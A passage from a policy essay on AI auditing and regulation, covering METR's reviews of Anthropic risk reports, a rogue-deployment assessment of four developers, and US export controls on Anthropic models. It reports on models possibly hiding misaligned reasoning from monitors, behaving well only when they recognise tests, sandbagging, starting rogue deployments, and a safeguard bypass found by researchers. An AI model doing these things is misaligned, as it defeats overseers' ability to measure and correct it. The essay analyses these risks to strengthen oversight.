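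The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, although they thought Opus 4 might be able to reason about misaligned goals without writing that reasoning where a monitor could see it. Their draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published review lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic fixed problems before publication. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

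The second review, in March 2026, assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw an unredacted report and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it found several of the supporting claims weak, and it thought Anthropic's tests might have missed misbehaviour because the model could recognise them as tests. Anthropic sent a revised report during the review. The reviewers said they would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

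That admission matters for anyone who wants an auditor to approve releases, because weeks of safe public use are good evidence about a model but are available only after its release. An auditor who had to give a verdict beforehand would have had only the weaker part of the case.

In May 2026 METR reviewed an Anthropic report whose evidence fell further short of its conclusion. Anthropic had argued in February that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could automate all of it. Based on the report alone, the reviewers would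 probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

They agreed with it anyway because, since the release, METR's own tests had shown that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had reported that it had automated one. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review to cover the changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic still relied substantially on evidence it had not published. The reviewers had not assessed whether it was right to leave that evidence out.

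A reader could take the May review as a pass, because the model was probably safe in this respect, or as a fail, because the document meant to show this did not do so. For a safety case, the poor evidence is the more serious finding, since a company that reaches the right answer from poor evidence may reach the wrong one next time. But Opus 4.6 had already been on the market for about three months, and nothing in the arrangement required Anthropic to do more than correct the text.

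### Four companies in one report

For its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR made its own assessment rather than checking a company's argument. It assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Between mid-February and mid-March, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to confidential information about how staff used and monitored them.

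The evaluators grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. They concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would survive a serious effort to shut it down. They expected this limit to weaken substantially in the coming months.

METR designed the exercise to recur periodically, independent of any product launch. This makes sense if the danger lies inside the company, because a model can do harm there months before customers see it. This timing also meant that no release depended on the result. In the report, METR describes how large a risk might be but doesn't say whether the four companies should have accepted it.

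### The assessment of November 2026

Six months later METR published its deepest investigation of a single company. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews. In mid-October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access".

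The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They measured the pace with a composite of many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. They guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

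*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic publicly claimed in August that AI had made its research faster but had not doubled its speed. The company was less certain in a confidential version shown to METR, where it put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one indicator implied 1.97. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed how much the public statement left out.

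The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy contains an early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review came out nearly four months after mid-July. If Anthropic really was moving at twice its earlier pace, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in about eight months.

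On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It may have been planning the announcement already, so the timing is only weak evidence that METR's findings prompted it.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that the company's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason has some merit, since publishing the details could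 add to the risks of faster AI research. But readers still have to take the conclusion largely on trust, which the audit was supposed to make unnecessary.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks they were worth accepting if the alternative was no report. He suggests that Congress should obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose a redacted report for the public and a complete one for the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator.

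### What tests of behaviour can't show

Much of the evidence in these reviews comes from behavioural tests. These are a good way to measure how often a model gets a dose wrong, but they are poor evidence that a model has no hidden goals, because a model with hidden goals might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 95% of test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those. If an auditor runs 20,000 tests, only 1,000 will go unrecognised, so the auditor should expect about one failure instead of 20 and would estimate a rate twenty times too low. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

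METR and Anthropic have disagreed over a related point. Anthropic argued in 2025 that a scheming model would gain little from sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests), because people give a weak model less important work. The METR reviewers replied that a model might hide its abilities, or mislead researchers about the trend, while it waited for a better opportunity. They treated this as a minor issue for Opus 4, whose abilities were limited, but it would be harder to dismiss for a more capable model.

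The usual reply is that a good audit examines more than the model's behaviour. Auditors at AAL-2 would examine a model's inner workings for signs of sandbagging and check that the model they tested is the one customers receive. They would also read internal records and interview staff. This answers part of the objection, because a falsified test log or a skipped test leaves traces outside the model. Detecting hidden goals remains largely a research problem, since the levels that offer the most assurance don't exist yet.

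Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that it is premature to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. When a model scores well on an alignment test, it is hard to know whether training made it trustworthy or taught it to pass the test. Developers' public claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove.

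Cotra wants outside evaluators to act more like scientists, producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, outside researchers could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could tell competent evaluators from merely friendly ones. On this view, an auditor's verdict is worth little unless readers can see how the auditor reached it. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, as its evaluators more or less acknowledged.

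The objection applies more to some AI systems than to others. An auditor could measure the risk of wrong answers from the pharmacy's assistant quite well today, because the errors are frequent enough to count and there is no obvious reason they would become rarer during an audit.

### Who pays the auditor and who controls the access

In most industries the audited company pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. A firm that specialised in auditing frontier AI developers would have the same problem from the start, because six companies signed the accord and losing any one of them as a client would hurt the firm's revenue.

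They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and a developer. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A levy on all developers, distributed by a third party, would be an obvious option, although large developers would presumably want a say in choosing that third party.

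METR avoids the problem of fees by relying on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. Money does not currently limit its work. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced commitments of about $71 million raised in six months. Skilled people may be scarcer. The November assessment took roughly 27 weeks of one person's time to cover one question at one company.

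An evaluator that refuses fees is still not independent, because it relies on the company for access. METR acknowledged in its report on the four developers that each could have left the pilot without outsiders knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. METR also said it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the omissions sound minor, but a reader can't confirm that they are. An auditor with a legal right of access would have had less reason to leave these things out.

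Companies' control over METR's published text has also varied widely, and it has not loosened steadily. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could edit the summary, which it then printed in its own documentation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They had agreed to those terms before employee-like access was announced and expected future terms to differ.

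| Published in 2026 | METR's work | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| May | Report on four developers | Withhold its own confidential information or leave the pilot, but not block the report |
| 1 September | Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 before release | Review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| 20 October | Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
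| 5 November | Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic | Redact confidential information; Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

The September evaluation was also the only one of the four that preceded a release, and it was limited. The evaluators had ten business days of access, Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff, and they called the result preliminary. METR had the most time and access when no release was pending, which is roughly the reverse of what a verdict on release would need.

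The post *total research transparency would be nice* criticizes current norms for making evaluators justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. If openness were the default and the company had to justify each redaction, some of that work would shift to the company, which has more lawyers.

### Staff who talk to evaluators

Auditors also depend on employees who will speak candidly, and dismissals at OpenAI raised doubts about how safe that is. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", as the Associated Press reported that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

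The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a joint letter, they said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company may reasonably discipline people who mishandle secrets, even when they share them with an evaluator it has invited in. OpenAI had also given evaluators real access. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and a researcher from another organisation attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. But whoever is right, an employee who is unsure which disclosures the company will later call a breach may decide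 not to mention an awkward fact in an interview.

Brundage and colleagues draw from aviation the lesson that people report safety problems only when they are protected from retaliation. A written agreement between a developer and an evaluator could specify what staff may discuss, with whom and through which channel, which would protect both staff and the company's secrets.

### Who counts as an auditor

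The accord requires an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but doesn't define who qualifies. Audit executives have pointed out this gap, and although they have a commercial interest in doing so because their firms sell such services, the gap is real. A large accountancy firm knows how to test controls and manage conflicts of interest, but may have nobody who can tell whether a model is sandbagging. A small research group may have that technical skill but lack the firm's experience with controls and conflicts of interest.

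For now, each developer chooses its own auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria that evaluators should meet, including expertise in testing frontier models and independence, which rules out owning equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. The company being audited therefore wrote the criteria and decides who meets them, although the criteria are sensible and publishing them lets outsiders object.

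Brundage and colleagues would give developers less control over that choice. An accreditation programme would certify auditors at several tiers and endorse them for particular specialities, so a lead auditor weak in biosecurity could bring in a subcontractor endorsed for it. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. The nonprofit could revoke the accreditation of negligent auditors, and the government would have to approve its standards.

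A body that accredits auditors would make it harder to hire a sympathetic but unqualified one. Its standards would determine whether auditors could fail a model for being too dangerous. If they covered only independence, competence and method, an accredited auditor could examine the pharmacy assistant's underlying model for a year, report its error rate accurately and still have no basis for calling that rate too high.

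## The view that a public authority should decide

A public authority could set the limit that an auditor needs, and perhaps apply it too. The argument for this is that the people exposed to an AI system's risks did not choose them. A parent who asks the pharmacy's assistant about a dose didn't pick the filter's threshold and can't find out what it is. With frontier models, the people at risk may have no link to the company. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients couldn't switch to another developer, because they were never customers. But they can vote, and a public authority answers to voters, at least indirectly. Levy and Perl's claim that a public authority should set δ needs an argument like this.

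Some developers accept that a public authority should decide. In a June 2026 blueprint for federal law, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reproduces the blueprint with a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organisation. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, also in June 2026, the company objected to how officials had acted but said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process, according to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

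A public authority could set a standard of acceptable risk, apply one to particular AI systems, or do both, as medicines regulators do for drugs.

### How medicines approval divides the work

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new medicine must first satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

1. After laboratory and animal tests, the company sends the FDA its plan for trials in people. It can start 30 days later unless the FDA objects.
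2. The company runs the trials, pays for them and submits the results with a proposed label, which sets out the medicine's uses, doses and warnings.
3. The FDA's own doctors, statisticians and other scientists examine the evidence. They can consult outside experts, whose advice does not bind the agency.
4. A senior FDA official approves the medicine for the uses on the label or declines to approve it. The FDA aims to decide on most entirely new medicines within about a year. If it is late, the medicine stays off the market.

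The drug company supplies the evidence because it knows the product best, but the FDA makes the decision. The FDA weighs the risks against the benefits instead of setting a single limit on side effects, so a treatment for a deadly cancer can have side effects that would rule out a headache pill. For medicines with a new active ingredient, it also publishes its reviewers' reasoning, including significant disagreements among them. An authority can therefore make a defensible safety judgment without a number like δ if it gives reasons others can examine.

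Approval leaves a good deal of responsibility with the maker, which must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days, keep the label up to date and sometimes carry out further studies. The maker can usually still be held liable for inadequate warnings. Doctors decide whether the medicine suits each patient. The FDA can withdraw its approval if new evidence changes the balance of benefits and risks.

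The pharmacy's assistant would fit this system fairly well. It has a defined use, its errors are common enough to count, and its results can be compared with the telephone line's. An authority could approve it for questions about adult doses and explain why 20 harmful answers a month are tolerable. Changes to the assistant would be harder to handle. A medicine's formula stays the same unless the maker applies to alter it, but the chain doubled the assistant's harmful answers by moving one filter setting. The authority would have to approve a range of settings or treat any large change as a new application.

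This approach suits a frontier model less well because the model has no single use, so there is no single benefit to weigh against the risk. An authority could still ask whether the model has capabilities that would be unacceptably dangerous in any use, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, but it would have to leave most other questions to whoever regulates each use.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

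The European Union's AI Act looks a little like medicines approval, but for most high-risk systems no public authority decides anything before the product goes on sale. Software that ranks job applicants is a good example, because the Act lists hiring among its high-risk uses. Once the relevant rules apply, its provider, the company that puts it on the market under its own name, will go through these steps:

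1. **Risk management.** The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, from both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It then adopts safeguards and tests the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance.
2. **Acceptance of residual risk.** Article 9 requires that the risk left over from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The phrase doesn't name the judge. Since the duty to comply falls on the provider, the provider makes the judgment.
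3. **Harmonised standards.** European standards bodies write technical standards at the Commission's request. If the provider follows a standard that the Commission has formally recognised, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.
4. **Conformity assessment.** For hiring software, the provider checks its own compliance. It then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity) and registers the system in an EU database.
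5. **Market surveillance.** After the system goes on sale, the provider monitors it and reports serious incidents. National authorities can demand documents, investigate and order the provider to correct or withdraw the system.

Some systems need an outside check at the fourth step. A notified body, usually a private organisation designated by a national authority, assesses many AI systems that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. It also assesses systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. A notified body can challenge a provider's reasoning about residual risk, but neither the Act nor the draft standard on risk management sets a maximum level for it to apply.

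The authority makes the final decision only after release. Under Article 82, if officials find that a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, they must require the provider to deal with it. Officials can therefore judge that a compliant system isn't safe enough, but this depends on someone noticing a problem. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects one good applicant in fifty may never produce a complaint, because rejected applicants rarely learn why.

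The pharmacy's assistant might avoid the process altogether, because it would probably fall outside the high-risk category if the chain offered it as a source of general information about medicines. If the chain instead promoted it for working out individual patients' doses, it could count as a medical device, and a notified body would normally have to assess it. The chain's description of the assistant would largely determine how much outside scrutiny it received.

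### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must assess and mitigate such risks. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

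The Code goes further than the Act's rules on high-risk systems because it describes how a company should decide whether a risk is acceptable:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks to assess. These must include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. For each, it defines measurable tiers of risk based largely on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
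3. It explains how it will use these tiers, or other criteria, to judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It must add a safety margin to allow for errors in its tests and safeguards.
4. It goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again.
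5. It sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in a report on each model.

The fourth step contains the stopping rule that the White House accord lacks. But under the Code, the company still sets the tiers and the margin, and decides whether the model is within them. The AI Office doesn't approve releases in advance, whereas in medicines a public official decides after the company argues its case. The AI Office can ask for information, test a model itself and have the Commission restrict or recall the model. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

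### Which European duties apply now

In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, largely because the harmonised standards were not ready. As of December 2026 the timetable is:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers, including those on systemic risk | 2 August 2025; models already on sale by then have until 2 August 2027 |
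| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| The duty to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

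Frontier developers must therefore already deal with systemic risk, but companies that sell hiring software do not yet have to judge residual risk acceptable under Article 9. For at least another year, the AI Act requires no one to make that judgment for most of the systems people encounter when they apply for a job or a loan. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and medical devices, still apply.

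### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US government began testing frontier models before it had any rules about them. On 5 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed so that CAISI can measure what a model could do if someone got past them. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. The testing is voluntary, and CAISI can't delay a release.

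On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its section on frontier models is mostly about their ability to find and exploit security flaws. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Lawfare. The order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence.

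The order doesn't say what officials should do if a model does worryingly well in the tests. Nitansha Bansal says the order's success depends partly on this, in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), a collection of comments from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. In the same collection, Tess deBlanc-Knowles adds that companies will find it hard to share an understanding of criteria that officials can't openly discuss. Kit Conklin prefers the voluntary approach because it lets the government learn about risks without slowing American companies in their race with China. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order created a useful framework for regulation but should have made it mandatory.

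The order also moved work away from CAISI, the agency with the most experience, by spreading responsibility for testing across several national security bodies instead of giving CAISI the central role. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Withholding evaluations makes it hard for voters to hold a public authority to account for its judgments.

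### The export controls of June 2026

Ten days after the president disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed one on two models. The episode ran as follows:

- **9 June.** Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work.
- **12 June.** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence. His letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.
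- **26 June.** Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations. He wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The department had also assessed "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
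- **30 June.** The department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. If so, the added risk was small. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless requests.

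The Center for AI Safety makes a reasonable case for intervening. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was the same model behind stronger safeguards. If those safeguards were easy to get past, the public had access to capabilities that Anthropic thought it shouldn't have. Anthropic's tests suggest the safeguards were much better than that, but officials on 12 June did not have the results of two further weeks of testing. Acting first and checking afterwards can be defensible when the harm might be severe.

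Giving no reasons is much harder to defend. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal basis. The Act lets the department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters for sales of chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly. The Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government action. Lutnick was a named official who made something close to a safety judgment, so he met part of the definition of an evaluative owner. But he gave the public almost no reasons, and it was unclear who could make him answer for the decision.

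The US also lifted the controls on terms that could stay in force. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. He said in a post, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

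### Licensing without published criteria

On the day the department partly lifted the controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early July the administration reportedly cleared the model for general release.

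Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single step creates a licence. The government now influences which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, but Congress has passed no law setting out how it should use this influence. Conner regards the export controls as an implicit threat that makes every later request hard to refuse.

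The administration finished the voluntary framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read it and open-source developers were mostly left out. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders still couldn't answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

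"Licensing" is accurate for Anthropic's two models in June, because supplying them to foreign nationals without permission would have been illegal. OpenAI received only a request, which it could in theory have refused. According to another Just Security article, a general permit system would need a basis in statute, and courts would quickly strike down one without it. The export controls avoided this problem by applying an existing law to one company at a time. Conner's description therefore slightly overstates the legal position, but it fairly describes how a developer's lawyers would see it.

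Anthropic has proposed criteria that could make such decisions more predictable. It wants to score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. A government could use a scale like this to explain when it will act. But Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so a public authority that adopted it unchanged would apply the industry's idea of a serious risk.

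### An evaluator that can't block a release

OpenAI's June blueprint would make government testing compulsory without giving the government a veto. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

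Khan points out that an evaluator without the power to withhold permission isn't really a gatekeeper. She compares the arrangement to a well-funded team of government testers with a disclosure rule. For most risks, she thinks disclosure and later liability are workable, since a company that ignored a published warning would look very bad in court. For catastrophic risks, they may come too late, because neither can undo a large attack.

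Khan is more critical of the rule on deadlines. The blueprint's requirement would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest, which might well be when several powerful models arrived at once. By contrast, the FDA keeps a new medicine off the market until it reaches a decision. A company can start human trials if the agency hasn't objected within 30 days, but a trial exposes far fewer people to the medicine than putting it on sale would. Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI runs late, which would avoid both automatic permission and indefinite delay.

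The blueprint also relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. It would have CAISI track recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, but there is no agreed way to measure it. CAISI would work out its methods with the developers, so companies might influence how danger is defined as well as supply the data. The blueprint also calls for Congress to override state laws on frontier safety. Khan warns that if this happened before the federal system worked, the US would lose rules such as California's while waiting for their replacement.

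Under the blueprint, a published government finding would be much harder to ignore than a private one, and it would give boards, insurers and courts evidence that doesn't come from the developer. The blueprint also avoids making one office the censor of every new model, an aim Khan considers legitimate. But the developer would still decide whether a model is safe enough.

Anthropic published a competing proposal eight days later. It would model AI testing on the Federal Aviation Administration and let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail. A public authority would then make the safety judgment, provided it also decided what counts as failing.

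### Whether governments have the capacity

A public authority needs experts who can test frontier models, and few governments employ many of them. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, said in June that the government had not hired the specialists it needed and was running an "almost vibes-based system" for approvals, as PYMNTS reported.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time for a single question. If five developers each released four major models a year, and officials studied ten questions about each model in the same depth, the work would take 5,400 weeks, or roughly 115 full-time experts. The numbers of releases and questions are guesses. A government could afford this. A draft bill in Congress implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Fatima Khan expects the main difficulty to be competing with the salaries that developers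 pay. She also argues that, with so few frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, which might be quicker than building a private industry of certified assessors.

Capacity would be a much greater problem if an authority tried to approve every use of AI. Thousands of companies build products like the pharmacy's assistant, and an office of 115 people couldn't examine them all. The EU relies on self-assessment partly for this reason. An authority with limited staff could approve frontier models individually and publish numerical limits for common lower-risk uses, so that companies could check their own systems against them.

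### Whether reviews would be too slow

AI models change faster than medicines. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and two further Opus models before Fable 5 appeared in June. A year-long review that began in February would still have been examining Opus 4.6 in December. Delay also harms people who would have benefited from a better model, and attackers may get similar abilities from foreign or open-weight models in the meantime.

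But an AI authority would not have to copy the FDA's timetable. A medicine takes years to test largely because people take years to fall ill or recover, while evaluators can run thousands of test conversations in a day. They could also start during training and re-examine later versions only after significant changes. The June episode suggests that early review can be less disruptive than late review. Commerce took 18 days to settle its concerns about Fable 5. That would have been a modest delay before launch, but the model was already on sale, so all its customers lost access to it.

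Congress could also speed up an authority by exempting it from the procedures US agencies normally follow when they change binding rules, such as consulting the public. Fatima Khan thinks those procedures help prevent companies from capturing the regulator and let businesses plan ahead. It may be better to keep the procedures for changes to the standard and let officials move quickly when they apply the standard to a model.

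### Whether politicians would misuse the power

A government that can block a model can demand concessions in return for approving it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that concessions that serve the public at first could later be used to restrict speech. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly gives one party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. The suspicion is plausible, since the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. There is no proof that this dispute caused the export controls, but it remains a possibility because the government gave no public reasons for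 them.

Conner proposes a law that would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to overrule the decision. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of a model's weights, its trained parameters, should include free-speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Some secrecy would still be necessary, because publishing a test of hacking ability could teach people to hack. An authority could keep the test secret and still publish the level that triggers action, the name of the official who decided and a summary of the reasons.

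The risk that officials will misuse their power is a strong objection to unchecked discretion, but a weaker one to a public authority with legal limits. In June 2026, an official took Anthropic's models off the market even though the United States had no AI licensing law. Such a law might have given the company published criteria to meet and a court to appeal to.

### False reassurance

Official involvement can make people too confident, even when no official has said that a system is safe. The maker of the hiring software will attach the CE mark itself, but the mark looks like a government seal. In its announcement about Fable 5, Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the model's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". A customer could easily read this as approval, although CAISI had no power to approve the model.

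Medicines regulators limit this problem by approving each drug for specific uses and printing the risks on the label. An AI authority could do the same and state which dangers it had examined. This would matter a great deal for frontier models, because most proposals cover only catastrophic risks. Fatima Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and other consumer harms. When Lutnick spoke of approving Fable 5, the published concerns were about hacking and foreign adversaries, not everyday errors such as wrong doses.

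## Whether dividing the judgment makes failures more likely

People who want one party to judge an AI system usually want to keep the other layers as a check. They disagree about how those layers affect the risk. Some argue that several layers catch more errors than one, because an auditor may catch what the developer missed. Others argue that the people responsible for each layer check less carefully because they trust the rest, so five partial checks may catch fewer errors than one careful check.

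### What would have to go wrong

The pharmacy assistant produces about 100 harmful answers a month, and its filter stops 80 of them. Suppose the chain also has a pharmacist read every answer before it goes out, and she would catch 80% of the harmful ones if she read carefully. If she does read carefully and her mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, 4 harmful answers a month reach customers instead of 20.

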